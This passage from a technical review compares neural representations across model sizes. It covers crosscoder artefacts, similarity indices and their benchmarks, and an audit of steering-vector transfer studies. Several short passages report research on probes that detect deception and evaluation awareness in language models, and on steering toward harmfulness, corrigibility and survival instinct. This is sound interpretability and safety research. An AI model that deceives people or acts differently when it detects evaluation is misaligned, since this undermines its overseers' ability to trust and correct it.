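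The lengths of the two vectors serve as a measure of where a feature belongs:

½ (1 + (‖d_B‖ − ‖d_A‖) / max(‖d_A‖, ‖d_B‖))

The relative decoder norm, ‖d_B‖/(‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖), is 0 when only network A has the feature, 1 when only B has it, and ½ when both have it equally. In the original crosscoder design, the L1 penalty for a feature with coefficient f is proportional to f(‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖), which makes some shared features look exclusive to one network.

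Suppose a concept, whenever it is present, contributes a vector of length 2 to A's activations and one of length 5 to B's. The true value of the measure is 0.8, since both networks represent the concept but B represents it more strongly. If the coefficient is fixed at 1 and the penalty is 4 per unit of length, the same calculation as for a single autoencoder makes the best lengths 2 less than the true ones. A's vector then has length 0 and B's has length 3, so the measure rises to 1. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

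Latent decoupling, the other artefact, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive ones. The shared feature adds f(‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖) to the penalty, and a pair of features, one exclusive to each network, adds f‖d_A‖ + f‖d_B‖. The crosscoder can therefore represent one common concept as two features, one listed as exclusive to A and the other as exclusive to B. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 1.

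They measured how common the problem is in Gemma 2 2B, comparing the model before and after chat training. For each feature that seemed exclusive to the chat model, they found the multiple of its chat vector that best fit the base model's activations, then divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. The ratio is near 0 if the base model lacks the concept and near 1 if both models have it equally. Computing the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and for its error distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 seemingly exclusive features failed this check. Most passed in a crosscoder that used BatchTopK instead of the penalty, because BatchTopK limits the number of active features and two features for one concept both count toward the limit. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a method for studying narrow fine-tuning, uses BatchTopK for the same reason.

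Shrinkage should be worse when the networks differ in size. The penalty deletes contributions below a fixed length, so if the small network's activations are generally smaller, it loses more of its vectors, and the large network appears to have many concepts that the small one lacks. Rescaling both sets of activations to the same average length would help, but a concept can still make up a smaller share of one network's activations than of the other's.

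*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses another remedy to compare ordinary language models with ones that send each token through only some of their parts. It designates some features as shared by both networks and gives them only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty, so that the exclusive features can represent what is really found in only one network. But each shared feature must have the same decoder vector in both networks, which is impossible when the networks have different widths.

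A crosscoder also doesn't remove the influence of the text. If two untrained networks read the same sentences, a feature for the word "the" would help rebuild the activations of both and would count as shared.

### Larger, steadier and causally tested dictionaries

One defense of the method is that missing features may only reflect a dictionary that is too small. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts systematically need larger dictionaries before a feature for them appears. A small model may therefore still represent some rare chemical even if its dictionary has no feature for it. This is a good reason not to treat an unmatched feature as a missing concept. It gives less support to the matches themselves, because the overlap between features learned from different random seeds falls as dictionaries grow, and Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders mostly missed the rare directions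 even when the dictionary had exactly the right size.

Another approach is to train for stability. More data alone isn't enough, since the share of unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main design levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. They had more success pooling the features of several runs, removing near-duplicates, and briefly training a new autoencoder initialized with the features that recurred most often. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Other teams build consistency into training, for example by training two autoencoders with different random seeds to agree.

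This last kind of stability is weak evidence about the network, because the method alone can produce it. For example, two autoencoders with the same frozen random vectors would agree perfectly. Stability under independent seeds is more informative. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same autoencoders on GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of cosine thresholds, although features from the random network could still get high automated interpretability scores.

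Causal tests offer the strongest defence of sparse-autoencoder features, because they check whether the network's later layers respond to them. Cunningham and colleagues edited Pythia 410M's activations while it completed sentences about, for example, Alice giving a snack to someone. They had to change fewer sparse-autoencoder features than principal components to make the model behave as if the sentence named a different person.

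Minder and colleagues added the chat model's features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With a BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 examined features that were more exclusive to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions early in a response, and the other half closed 6%. But over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as all of its features together.

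In Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts did as well as fully trained ones, so causal success also needs to be compared with a baseline. Two matched features can each have a causal effect in their own model without doing the same job. Testing for that requires deleting each feature from its own model and comparing how the predictions change on the same text.

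### Separating the network from the method

Suppose that 30% of the features in a 2B model's dictionary have a partner in a 9B model's dictionary. Interpreting that figure requires a baseline, such as the match rate between two dictionaries trained on the 2B model with different seeds. If those match at only 35%, the 9B model resembles the 2B model almost as much as this method can detect, and the unmatched 70% is hardly evidence of a difference. If they match at 80%, most of the unmatched 70% must come from the 9B model or its dictionary. Training another dictionary on the 2B model, with as many features as the 9B model's dictionary, shows how much of it feature splitting alone would cause.

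Autoencoders trained in the same way on untrained copies of both models provide a baseline. If their features match at a rate of 25%, most of the 30% comes from the text. Grouping the matched pairs by token entropy helps locate the remainder, because a match between features that fire on many different words is harder to explain by the text than a match between two features for "the". Chen and colleagues avoided training a second dictionary by using a linear map to carry the small model's features into the large one, but this replaces uncertainty about the matching with uncertainty about the map.

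## Does any index come out best when they are tested against each other?

No index has consistently come out best. Testing them is hard because nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, so a score of 0.78 can't be checked against a correct value. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) observes that researchers can mostly compare a similarity measure only with other measures, which is why the choice among them is still open after a decade.

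Researchers have tested indexes in two ways. One is to build groups of networks that should differ in a known respect and check that the index rates networks within a group as more alike, as Kornblith and colleagues did when they matched layers. The other is to measure how differently two networks behave and check whether the index's score changes accordingly, as Ding and colleagues did after deleting principal components. The first method assumes that the networks learned what the researchers intended. The second assumes that a difference in behaviour comes from the layer being compared and not from the classifier applied to it.

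### Twenty-four indices, six tests

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) used both approaches to compare 24 indices on 14 architectures and seven datasets. Seven of the architectures classify images, three process language, and four are graph networks, which classify items by their links, such as citations between papers.

Two of the six tests compare the indices with the networks' behaviour. The researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed, which gives 45 pairs. Across these pairs, they correlated each index's scores with the difference in accuracy and with the difference in outputs on individual inputs.

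Three tests use groups of five networks. In one, the groups trained on correct labels, random labels or a mixture. In another, they trained on data with an artificial shortcut that revealed the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance. In the third, they trained on data altered to different degrees. In these tests, an index scores 1 if it rates every pair from the same group as more similar than every mixed pair. An index that ordered the pairs at random would score roughly the fraction of pairs that come from the same group, which is 0.17 for five groups and 0.44 for two. The last test checks whether the similarity between two layers of one network falls as the distance between them grows.

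The table gives results for BERT on the sentiment of film reviews. Jaccard similarity is closely related to mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. It divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets, so sharing five of ten neighbours gives 0.33 instead of 0.5.

| Test | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
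| Difference in outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Altered training data | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Each index does well on some tests and badly on others, and none tracks small differences in accuracy between models trained from different seeds. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best in vision, and neighbour-based measures did well on graphs. Procrustes always ranked in the top half but never first. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation, which compares tables of distances instead of inner products.

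These rankings also depend on settings. On one graph network, the correlation between Procrustes scores and differences in outputs was 0.63 when the researchers scaled both layers to the same overall size, and −0.18 when they didn't. They ran GULP, which lies between CKA and CCA, without its penalty on large weights. This brings it close to CCA, and on five of the six BERT tests its result was within 0.03 of PWCCA's, and both did poorly. Yet the earlier survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes a study in which GULP, with a tuned penalty, was the best of the indices tested at clustering image classifiers. GULP's low rank may therefore be due more to this setting than to the index itself.

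All six tests in ReSi use only the order of the scores. Procrustes distance and the corresponding angle get identical results in every column of the benchmark's example table, because one always rises with the other. An index can therefore do well even if its scores are all too high, and a researcher can't use the benchmark to judge whether a score of 0.8 is high.

### Scores against behaviour

Bo and colleagues correlated the scores of eight indices with how similarly pairs of models behaved. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of their 19 vision models, using 20 image datasets, and measured how similarly each pair of models classified the images. Their nine measures of behaviour included whether two models gave similar probabilities, confused the same classes and failed on the same images.

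The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.53 for RSA, but only 0.30 for linear predictivity (the held-out fit of a ridge regression, averaged over both directions) and 0.22 for CCA. The measures of behaviour agreed with each other much better (0.85 on average) than the indices did (0.58), which is a reason to judge the indices by behaviour.

This ranking may not hold generally, because the models included untrained versions of four architectures. Untrained networks behave very differently from trained ones, so an index that only separates the two groups will still correlate with behaviour. Procrustes separated them by 3.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. The order might change if only trained models were compared, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore finer distinctions.

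The other problem is that most of the layers had more neurons (2,048 to 4,096) than the datasets had images (typically 160 to 1,500). In that situation, CCA can rate even unrelated layers as identical. Unless the layers' dimensionality was reduced first, CCA had little chance of tracking behaviour here, so its low correlation isn't good evidence against CCA on larger datasets.

### Which differences should count?

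Other researchers judge an index by how well it separates families of models, such as convolutional networks and Transformers. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) finds that indices that allow less freedom in aligning two networks separate families better. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) similarly finds that indices sensitive to geometry or to the responses of single neurons do best, while indices of linearly accessible information do much worse.

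Bo and colleagues' results show why separating architectures well can be a misleading test of an index. Soft matching, which pairs individual neurons across networks and lets one neuron have several partners, separated architectures best, but most of their behavioural measures hardly separated them. If convolutional networks and Transformers classify images in much the same way, an index that sets them far apart is sensitive to differences that matter little for behaviour. The weak separation by linearly accessible information may likewise be correct, because that information may be much the same in every family, as the second of these papers suggests. *Measuring the Measures* acknowledges that models from different families may sometimes converge.

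Behaviour is an imperfect standard for judging an index, because networks that behave identically can get different similarity scores. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) studies changes to a network's weights that leave its output unchanged. Such changes can move the network's similarity to a fixed reference network across a range of scores. For a common class of neurons that includes ReLU, the range at each width contains the ranges at all smaller widths, up to a point where it stops growing. Networks that compute entirely different functions can approach the same limits, and in some cases the upper limit is 1 even though the reference computes another function. A wide network's score can therefore vary at least as much as a narrow one's without any change in behaviour. However, the proof only shows which scores are possible,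 and training may produce only a small part of the range.

### One name, several formulas

Even researchers who agree on an index may not compute the same thing. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, collected about 100 measures from 14 software packages. They needed 12 names to describe the versions of CKA in five code repositories. They ran these versions on 100 pairs of artificial datasets, each consisting of a dataset and a copy with added noise. The versions gave widely different scores for the same pair, and no simple rescaling converted one version's scores into another's.

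The versions differ in three choices, and a paper has to state all of them if others are to reproduce its score:

- the kernel, with its bandwidth if it is an RBF kernel;
- the estimator of HSIC, which can be the original one, the unbiased one from Song and colleagues, or a third that centres the Gram matrices and then drops their diagonals;
- the final transformation, since some programs return the cosine and others its arccosine, which is a distance.

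The networks A and B from earlier, with activations u1, u2 and 3u1, u2, u3 on eight photographs, show how much this matters.

| Kernel | Estimator | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Original | Cosine | 0.78 |
| Linear | Diagonal dropped after centring | Cosine | 0.72 |
| Linear | Unbiased | Cosine | 0.71 |
| RBF, σ = 0.4 of the median | Original | Cosine | 0.75 |
| Linear | Original | Angle in radians | 0.68 |

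The last row is the easiest to misread, because 0.68 looks like a similarity but is a distance. The choice of estimator matters less with more inputs, because the original estimator's bias is inversely proportional to their number. Cloos and colleagues used only 40 inputs, so their estimators disagree more than they would in a study of thousands of tokens. The kernel and the final transformation matter at any sample size.

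Procrustes has the same problem. The Procrustes cosine of A and B is 0.85. Bo and colleagues scale both layers to size 1 and report one minus the distance, which gives 0.46. Gröger and colleagues instead divide the distance by the size of the second layer. Their formula gives 0.33 if B comes second and −0.58 if A does. A small and a large network whose activations differ in overall size could therefore get very different scores depending on which comes second.

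Analysis choices can change the results of neuroscience studies. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* describes a case in which seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain-imaging data. Each team chose a different workflow, and the teams reported different results.

### Does the ranking survive a change of data?

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, used 64 vision models and 23 datasets to test whether the order of model pairs by similarity stays the same across datasets even when the scores vary. They computed linear CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, then correlated the pairs' scores on one dataset with their scores on another.

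The correlation between scores on different datasets averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so scores on one dataset predict a little over half of the variation in scores on another. The ranking of pairs of networks is mostly stable across datasets, but a particular pair's score can change a lot, and pairs with intermediate similarity varied most. Scores on aircraft photographs and on medical images correlated poorly with scores on almost every other dataset.

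The training objective had the largest effect on how consistent the scores were. Scores were most consistent among models trained on images without labels, and least consistent between ordinary classifiers and models trained on images with captions. Size had a smaller effect. Correlations were higher when both models in a pair came from the same size category than when one was small and the other very large, so the order is somewhat less dependable for comparisons across sizes than within one size.

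The link between similarity and performance also varied with the dataset. On single-domain datasets, such as flowers, pairs of models with low CKA differed more in accuracy. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. If this holds for other measures of behaviour, the index that best tracks behaviour on one dataset may not do so on another.

### Newer indices

*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) proposes an index that replaces CKA's Gram matrix with one that records only each input's nearest neighbours, with weights that add up to the same total for every input. On ReSi, this index had the best average rank in vision and tied with other local measures on graphs, but CKA was clearly best for language. A simpler version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours did about as well as the new index and sometimes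 better.

*From Layers to Networks* (2026) compares many layers at once by modelling how a random walk would spread from input to input. In eight ReSi results that relate scores to behaviour, one of its two CKA variants beat ordinary CKA five times and lost three times, while the other was almost indistinguishable from it. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) proposes measures for representations that lie on curved surfaces. The Triplet and Quadruplet Similarity Indices, also from 2026, compare how two networks rank relative distances, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*

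The ReSi results for the first two indices come from the people who proposed them, and no independent tests of any of these indices seem to have appeared yet. A public benchmark helps because it fixes the tests and trained networks in advance, but authors still choose their own index's settings and which parts of the benchmark to run. Islam and colleagues, for example, used one of the two vision datasets and one of the two language datasets.

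### Tests across sizes

ReSi contains networks of several sizes, including ResNets with 18, 34 and 101 layers, but the researchers compared each network only with others of the same architecture. The rankings therefore apply within one size. Bo and colleagues compared layers of different widths, but width varied along with architecture in their models. They checked the influence of width for only one index, soft matching, by sampling 768 neurons from every layer, and the result hardly changed. Ciernik and colleagues covered a wide range of sizes but tested whether scores were stable, not whether they were correct.

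*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) relates the similarity between language models to how they behave when they interact, using a method that can compare models of different depths and widths. The trends were the same for four variants of CKA. This is some evidence that the choice of variant didn't matter, but it doesn't show whether a different kind of index would have done better.

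Nobody appears to have built small and large networks with a known relationship and tested which index recovers it. ReSi's shortcut test could be extended to do this by training narrow and wide networks, some with the shortcut and some without. The test would check whether an index rates a narrow network that uses the shortcut as closer to a wide one that also uses it than to a wide one that doesn't. This would be harder than the existing tests because networks of one architecture usually have similar chance baselines, which largely cancel when only the order of scores counts. The baselines may not cancel across sizes, since the baseline of ordinary CKA rises with effective dimension. If the wide network without the shortcut had the higher effective dimension, ordinary CKA could wrongly rate it as closer to the narrow one. CKA ranked first among language models in ReSi, but that is not evidence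 that it would pass this test.

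## How should a small and a large language model be compared?

Nobody seems to have tested the similarity indices on small and large networks with a known relationship, so a comparison across sizes has to include its own checks. The Pythia language models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters are a convenient example. They share training data and a tokenizer, which removes two reasons for them to differ. The smaller model has 24 layers of 1,024 neurons, and the larger has 32 layers of 4,096.

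The researcher should write down the claims before computing anything, because a claim about a whole layer and a claim about one concept need different evidence. Suppose the claims are that the two models arrange their representations of ordinary text similarly, and that both represent whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural and use this to choose the verb form. Refusal wouldn't work as the example concept because nobody trained these models to refuse requests.

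### Choosing texts and tokens

Testing the claim about whole layers requires ordinary text, in roughly the mixture the models were trained on. The researcher feeds each text to both models and records the activations at one token, chosen at random but never among the first few, where very large activations occur. Ten tokens from one text carry less information than one token from each of ten texts, and shuffling tokens from the same text individually gives a misleading chance level.

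Testing the claim about grammatical number requires controlled sentence openings, such as "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinet", which the model continues with "is" or "are". All four combinations of singular and plural nouns should appear equally often, or the researcher might find a direction for the number of the last noun instead of the subject. The openings should also have the same length. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception detector built on the Qwen model family seemed to work on another family, Phi-3, with a score of 0.96, but the score fell to near 0 when the researchers matched the prompts for length.

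### How many inputs

The chance baseline of ordinary CKA is √(γ_A γ_B)/(n − 1), where γ_A and γ_B are the layers' effective dimensions and n is the number of inputs. To keep the baseline at a chosen level b, the researcher needs

n = 1 + √(γ_A γ_B) / b

| Effective dimensions | Inputs for a baseline of 0.05 | Inputs for a baseline of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 200 | 2,001 | 10,001 |
| 200 and 800 | 8,001 | 40,001 |
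| 1,024 and 4,096 (the largest possible) | 40,961 | 204,801 |

The number of texts in the last row is safe for any activations but probably far larger than necessary. A pilot run can estimate the effective dimensions, though the usual estimate is too low when there are few inputs. By Chun and colleagues' approximation, a pilot with 1,000 texts would measure true dimensions of 50 and 200 as about 48 and 167, if we treat the neurons as the full set rather than a sample. The formula would then give about 8,900 texts instead of 10,001. An estimator that corrects for the number of inputs avoids this underestimate.

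Calculating the chance baseline is less critical with debiased CKA, because that baseline is zero. With 10,000 texts, unrelated models would typically score about 0.00014 in magnitude. The researcher should still repeat the comparison on a second set of 10,000 texts.

### Layers and indices

The two models have 24 and 32 layers, which gives 768 pairs of layers. The simplest choice is to fix a few pairs in advance at the same relative depth, such as layers 6 and 8, 12 and 16, and 18 and 24. But corresponding layers may not lie at the same relative depth. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) studied directions that distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. The depth of these directions shifted with model size in the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, but the pattern didn't hold in every family.

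A search over all 768 pairs avoids that risk if the calibration repeats the whole search for every shuffle. Gröger and colleagues also compute a p-value from K shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (K + 1)

With 200 shuffles, p can't fall below 1/201 ≈ 0.005. Testing three fixed layer pairs with two indices makes six tests, which lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.05/6 ≈ 0.008, so 200 shuffles are enough. Testing all 768 pairs separately with one index would take at least 15,359 shuffles, whereas testing only their maximum takes no more shuffles than testing a single pair.

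Debiased CKA and mutual nearest-neighbour overlap complement each other, because CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, while the overlap depends only on which inputs are close to each other. With 10,000 texts and k = 100, the chance level of the overlap is 0.01. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found strong alignment between open-weight language models in the overall pattern of distances and weaker alignment in the neighbourhoods of single sentences, so either kind of index alone would have shown only part of the result. If CKA is low and neighbour overlap is high, the researcher should check whether a few outlying texts are responsible.

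### Three reference points

A researcher can conclude little from a score of 0.60 between the two models without computing the same index for three other comparisons, using the same texts and layers. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Comparison | Debiased CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 410M and 6.9B, texts shuffled | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 410M and 6.9B, both untrained | 0.30 | 0.10 |
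| 410M and 6.9B, both trained | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Two 410M models with different seeds | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The shuffled pairs give the chance level, and the untrained pair shows how much agreement comes from the text alone. The two seeds, like the 410M pair in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show how similar separately trained models of one size are. In the table, training raises CKA between the two sizes by 0.30 over the untrained pair, while the two seeds are 0.50 above it. For neighbour overlap the gains are 0.20 and 0.45, so the models of different sizes fall further short of the seed pair on neighbour overlap than on CKA.

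The seed pair gives only a loose ceiling on similarity, because narrow layers that behave like random samples of a wide layer resemble it more than they resemble each other. A second 6.9B model would provide a ceiling for the larger size, but training one takes far more compute.

### Would the scores point to the right network?

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether similarity scores can identify a network when the correct one is among the candidates. Neuroscientists rank artificial networks by their similarity to brain recordings. Han and colleagues replaced the recordings with activations from a known network, the target, and compared it with six candidates: three convolutional networks, a recurrent network, a Transformer and a network built from fully connected layers. One candidate always had the target's architecture but a different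 random seed, except when the target was the fully connected network, whose matching candidate had identical weights. They sampled 3,000 neurons from each target layer and used 3,200 images of synthetic objects.

With linear regression, the correct architecture scored highest for most target layers, but another architecture scored higher for several layers of three networks. The recurrent network best predicted some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, so a neuroscientist would have drawn a false conclusion about how the system works. CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target tested, although some wrong candidates came close. The margin was larger when all the neurons in the target layers were used.

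They then made the test more realistic by excluding the target's own architecture from the candidates, which were 12 convolutional networks and 14 Transformers. The scores only had to show which of the two classes the target belonged to. The table gives the number of target layers for which the two classes' scores did not differ significantly.

| Target | Layers tested | Undecided with CKA | Undecided with regression |
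|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (Transformer) | 24 | 7 | 1 |

So these indices are better at recognising a near copy than at identifying what kind of network the target is. Comparing a small model with a large one resembles the second, harder test, because neither is a copy of the other.

The target was easier to identify with photographs and synthetic objects than with images of texture and noise, and photographs from the web worked at least as well as the dataset used to train the networks. But the texture set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000. This may explain part of its worse result, because Han and colleagues used ordinary CKA, whose chance baseline is higher with few inputs, and a higher baseline pushes the scores of right and wrong candidates closer together.

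The same test works for Pythia. The researcher treats one 410M model as the unknown target and uses the other 410M seed and the 160M, 1.4B and 6.9B models as candidates. If the 6.9B model scores highest, either the index favours large models or the score between the two seeds isn't a ceiling, so a high score between 410M and 6.9B is hard to interpret. This is a particular risk with regression, because it favours layers with a higher effective dimension.

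### Altering a direction in both models

Similar layers don't guarantee similar behaviour. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that models can agree in their representations while disagreeing in their reasoning. The claim about grammatical number therefore needs an experiment that changes the activations:

1. In each model, subtract the average activations for singular subjects from those for plural subjects. The result is that model's number direction.
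2. Remove each activation's component along this direction, and measure how often the model still gives the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one. The test sentences should use nouns that did not appear in step 1.
3. Fit a linear map from the 410M to the 6.9B model on the ordinary texts, carry the small model's direction across, and remove the carried direction from the 6.9B model.
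4. Repeat step 3 with a random direction of equal variance, with a map fitted on shuffled texts, and with an untrained 410M model as the source.

Suppose the 6.9B model picks the right verb in 95% of 1,000 test sentences. Removing its own number direction lowers this to 60%, removing the carried direction lowers it to 70%, and none of the controls lowers it below 93%. The carried direction therefore has 25/35 ≈ 71% of the effect of the model's own direction. With 1,000 sentences, the standard error of an accuracy of 70% is about 1.4 percentage points. The refusal curves that Bello and colleagues published use only 15 responses per point, so the standard error of each point can be as large as 13 percentage points.

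If accuracy doesn't fall, that is weaker evidence, because later layers may recompute the subject's number from the earlier words. Removing the direction from the later layers too, and at every token, would test this.

A successful intervention also supports only the claim that interventions transfer between models, not that interpretations do. Vitenko transferred a steering direction from a model with 1.7 billion parameters to much larger ones, but using the small model to interpret the larger ones worked less well. A tool trained on the small model turned activations into written explanations and rebuilt the activations from them. The rebuilt activations kept 63% of the variance on the small model, but only 33% to 39% when linear maps were used to apply the tool to models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The explanations contained little that was specific to the larger model.

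### How many sizes make a trend

Comparing two models can't show that similarity rises or falls with size. If size had no effect, all m! orderings of the scores for m sizes would be equally likely, so the chance that the scores rise at every step would be 1/m!.

| Number of sizes | Exact one-sided p-value of a perfect rise |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| 4 | 1/24 ≈ 0.04 |
| 5 | 1/120 ≈ 0.008 |

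A trend across model sizes needs at least four sizes to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With four, it reaches the threshold only if the researcher predicted the direction in advance and no score is out of order. With five, one pair of neighbouring scores can be swapped, since five of the 120 possible orderings are at least that close to a perfect rise (5/120 ≈ 0.04). Adding layers, data sets or reference models makes each score more precise but doesn't increase the number of sizes.

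*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) concludes from two OLMo-2 models, with 1.5 and 7.3 billion parameters, that the geometry of moral concepts persists as models grow. The average cosine between concept directions was 0.22 to 0.27 across the layers of the small model and 0.19 to 0.24 across those of the large one. But two models can have the same average while different pairs of concepts lie close together. The study also reports that the larger model was more robust, but with only two models, the larger one would come out ahead half the time by chance.

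A real trend with size can have several possible causes. From Pythia 410M to 6.9B, width quadruples, depth increases by a third and the number of parameters grows about 17-fold, while the models also become better at predicting text. Some pairs of Pythia models separate width from depth. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers but differ in width, while the 1B and 1.4B models have the same width but 16 and 24 layers. The number of parameters still changes within each pair.

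### Sizes outside the measured range

Suppose a researcher measures models of five sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and fits a line to the scores. If the scores scatter around the line with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the fitted line is 0.45σ at the middle size. Two steps beyond the largest model, at about 70 billion parameters, it is 1.34σ, three times as large. This calculation assumes that the line continues beyond the largest model, which can't be checked from the five measurements. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes for evaluation awareness improved with model size along a power law in four model families. The probes' score can't exceed 1, so the curve must eventually flatten.

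Some concepts seem to become detectable only above a certain model size. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than guessing at 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70% to 80% accurate above 7 billion. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that only more capable models have a consistent direction for truth. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that, in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the representations of different kinds of deception overlapped less as the models grew. A probe that detects several kinds in a small model might therefore detect fewer in a large one.

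*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that AI companies publish small counterparts of their largest models. The proposal depends on safety interventions transferring reliably from small models to much larger ones. Part of its evidence is that steering vectors transfer between Llama 3 models of at most 8 billion parameters. Vitenko's result extends this range to 235 billion parameters, but only for one direction in one model family.

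### Auditing a claim about harmfulness

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, claim that language models represent concepts in a fundamentally universal way across architectures, training data and scales. They studied eleven concepts, including harmfulness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and survival instinct. For each concept, they computed a steering vector in one model from contrasting pairs of texts, used a linear map to transfer it to another model, and measured how the second model's answers changed.

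Most comparisons were between three chat models of similar size: Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The main evidence about scale comes from transferring a harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B to Qwen2 7B. The transferred vector made 88% of the larger model's outputs harmful (the study's text gives 86% in one place), the same share as the 7B model's own vector. Steering the 0.5B model with its own vector made only 54% of its outputs harmful.

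The weakness is in how they fitted the map. In these experiments they used the same texts that defined the steering vector. Let X and Y be the activations of the source and target models on those texts. For seven of the concepts, the source's vector is the average difference between the two kinds of text, which we can write as cᵀX, where c holds a positive weight for each text of one kind and a negative weight for each of the other. The least-squares map is X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, so the carried vector is

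cᵀXX⁺Y

If there are fewer texts than neurons in the source layer and the rows of X are linearly independent, XX⁺ is the identity matrix, so the carried vector is cᵀY, the target model's own steering vector. Replacing the source model's activations with random numbers would give the same result. With more texts than neurons, the carried vector still equals cᵀY whenever some weighted sum of the source's neurons separates the two kinds of text exactly.

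The published scores look like this. The table shows the probability (%) that Llama 2 gave to the answer matching the concept.

| Concept | No steering | Llama 2's own vector | Carried from Qwen2 7B | Carried from Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 63.8 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Survival instinct | 33.9 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Refusal | 74.2 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

For harmfulness, the vector was instead the first principal component of the differences between paired texts. The source model has some influence here because it determines how much weight each text gets, but the carried vector is still a weighted sum of the target's own activations on texts about harm. That could explain why the 0.5B model's vector worked better in the 7B model than in the 0.5B model itself.

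Huang and colleagues ran two controls on the seven concepts. They added the source's vector without any map, where the widths allowed it, and they used a matrix of random numbers as the map. In both controls, the target mostly stayed at about 50% when choosing between two answers, so some fitted map is necessary. Neither control tests whether the result depends on what the source model has learned. A map fitted on shuffled texts wouldn't test this either, because shuffling mixes up the two kinds of text, which would be enough to make the vector fail. An untrained source model with its own fitted map would test it, but they didn't run that control.

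Another of their experiments is more convincing. They fitted the map on texts about a concept other than harmfulness, then used it to transfer the harmfulness vector between the three larger models. On average over the six combinations, 51% of outputs were harmful, with a range from 32% to 94%. The average was 94% when the map was fitted on texts about harm, and 1% without steering. A map that had not been fitted on harmful texts still transferred part of the concept, which is evidence that models of different families share linear structure.

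But those three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so this evidence isn't about differences in size. The transfer from 0.5B to 7B used a map fitted on the concept's own texts. It shows that the 7B model has a direction that produces harmful outputs, and that the 0.5B model's activations on the paired texts helped recover it. It doesn't show that the two models represent harmfulness alike. To test that for this pair of sizes, one could refit the map on unrelated text, as Bello and colleagues did for refusal between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and add an untrained 0.5B model as a source.
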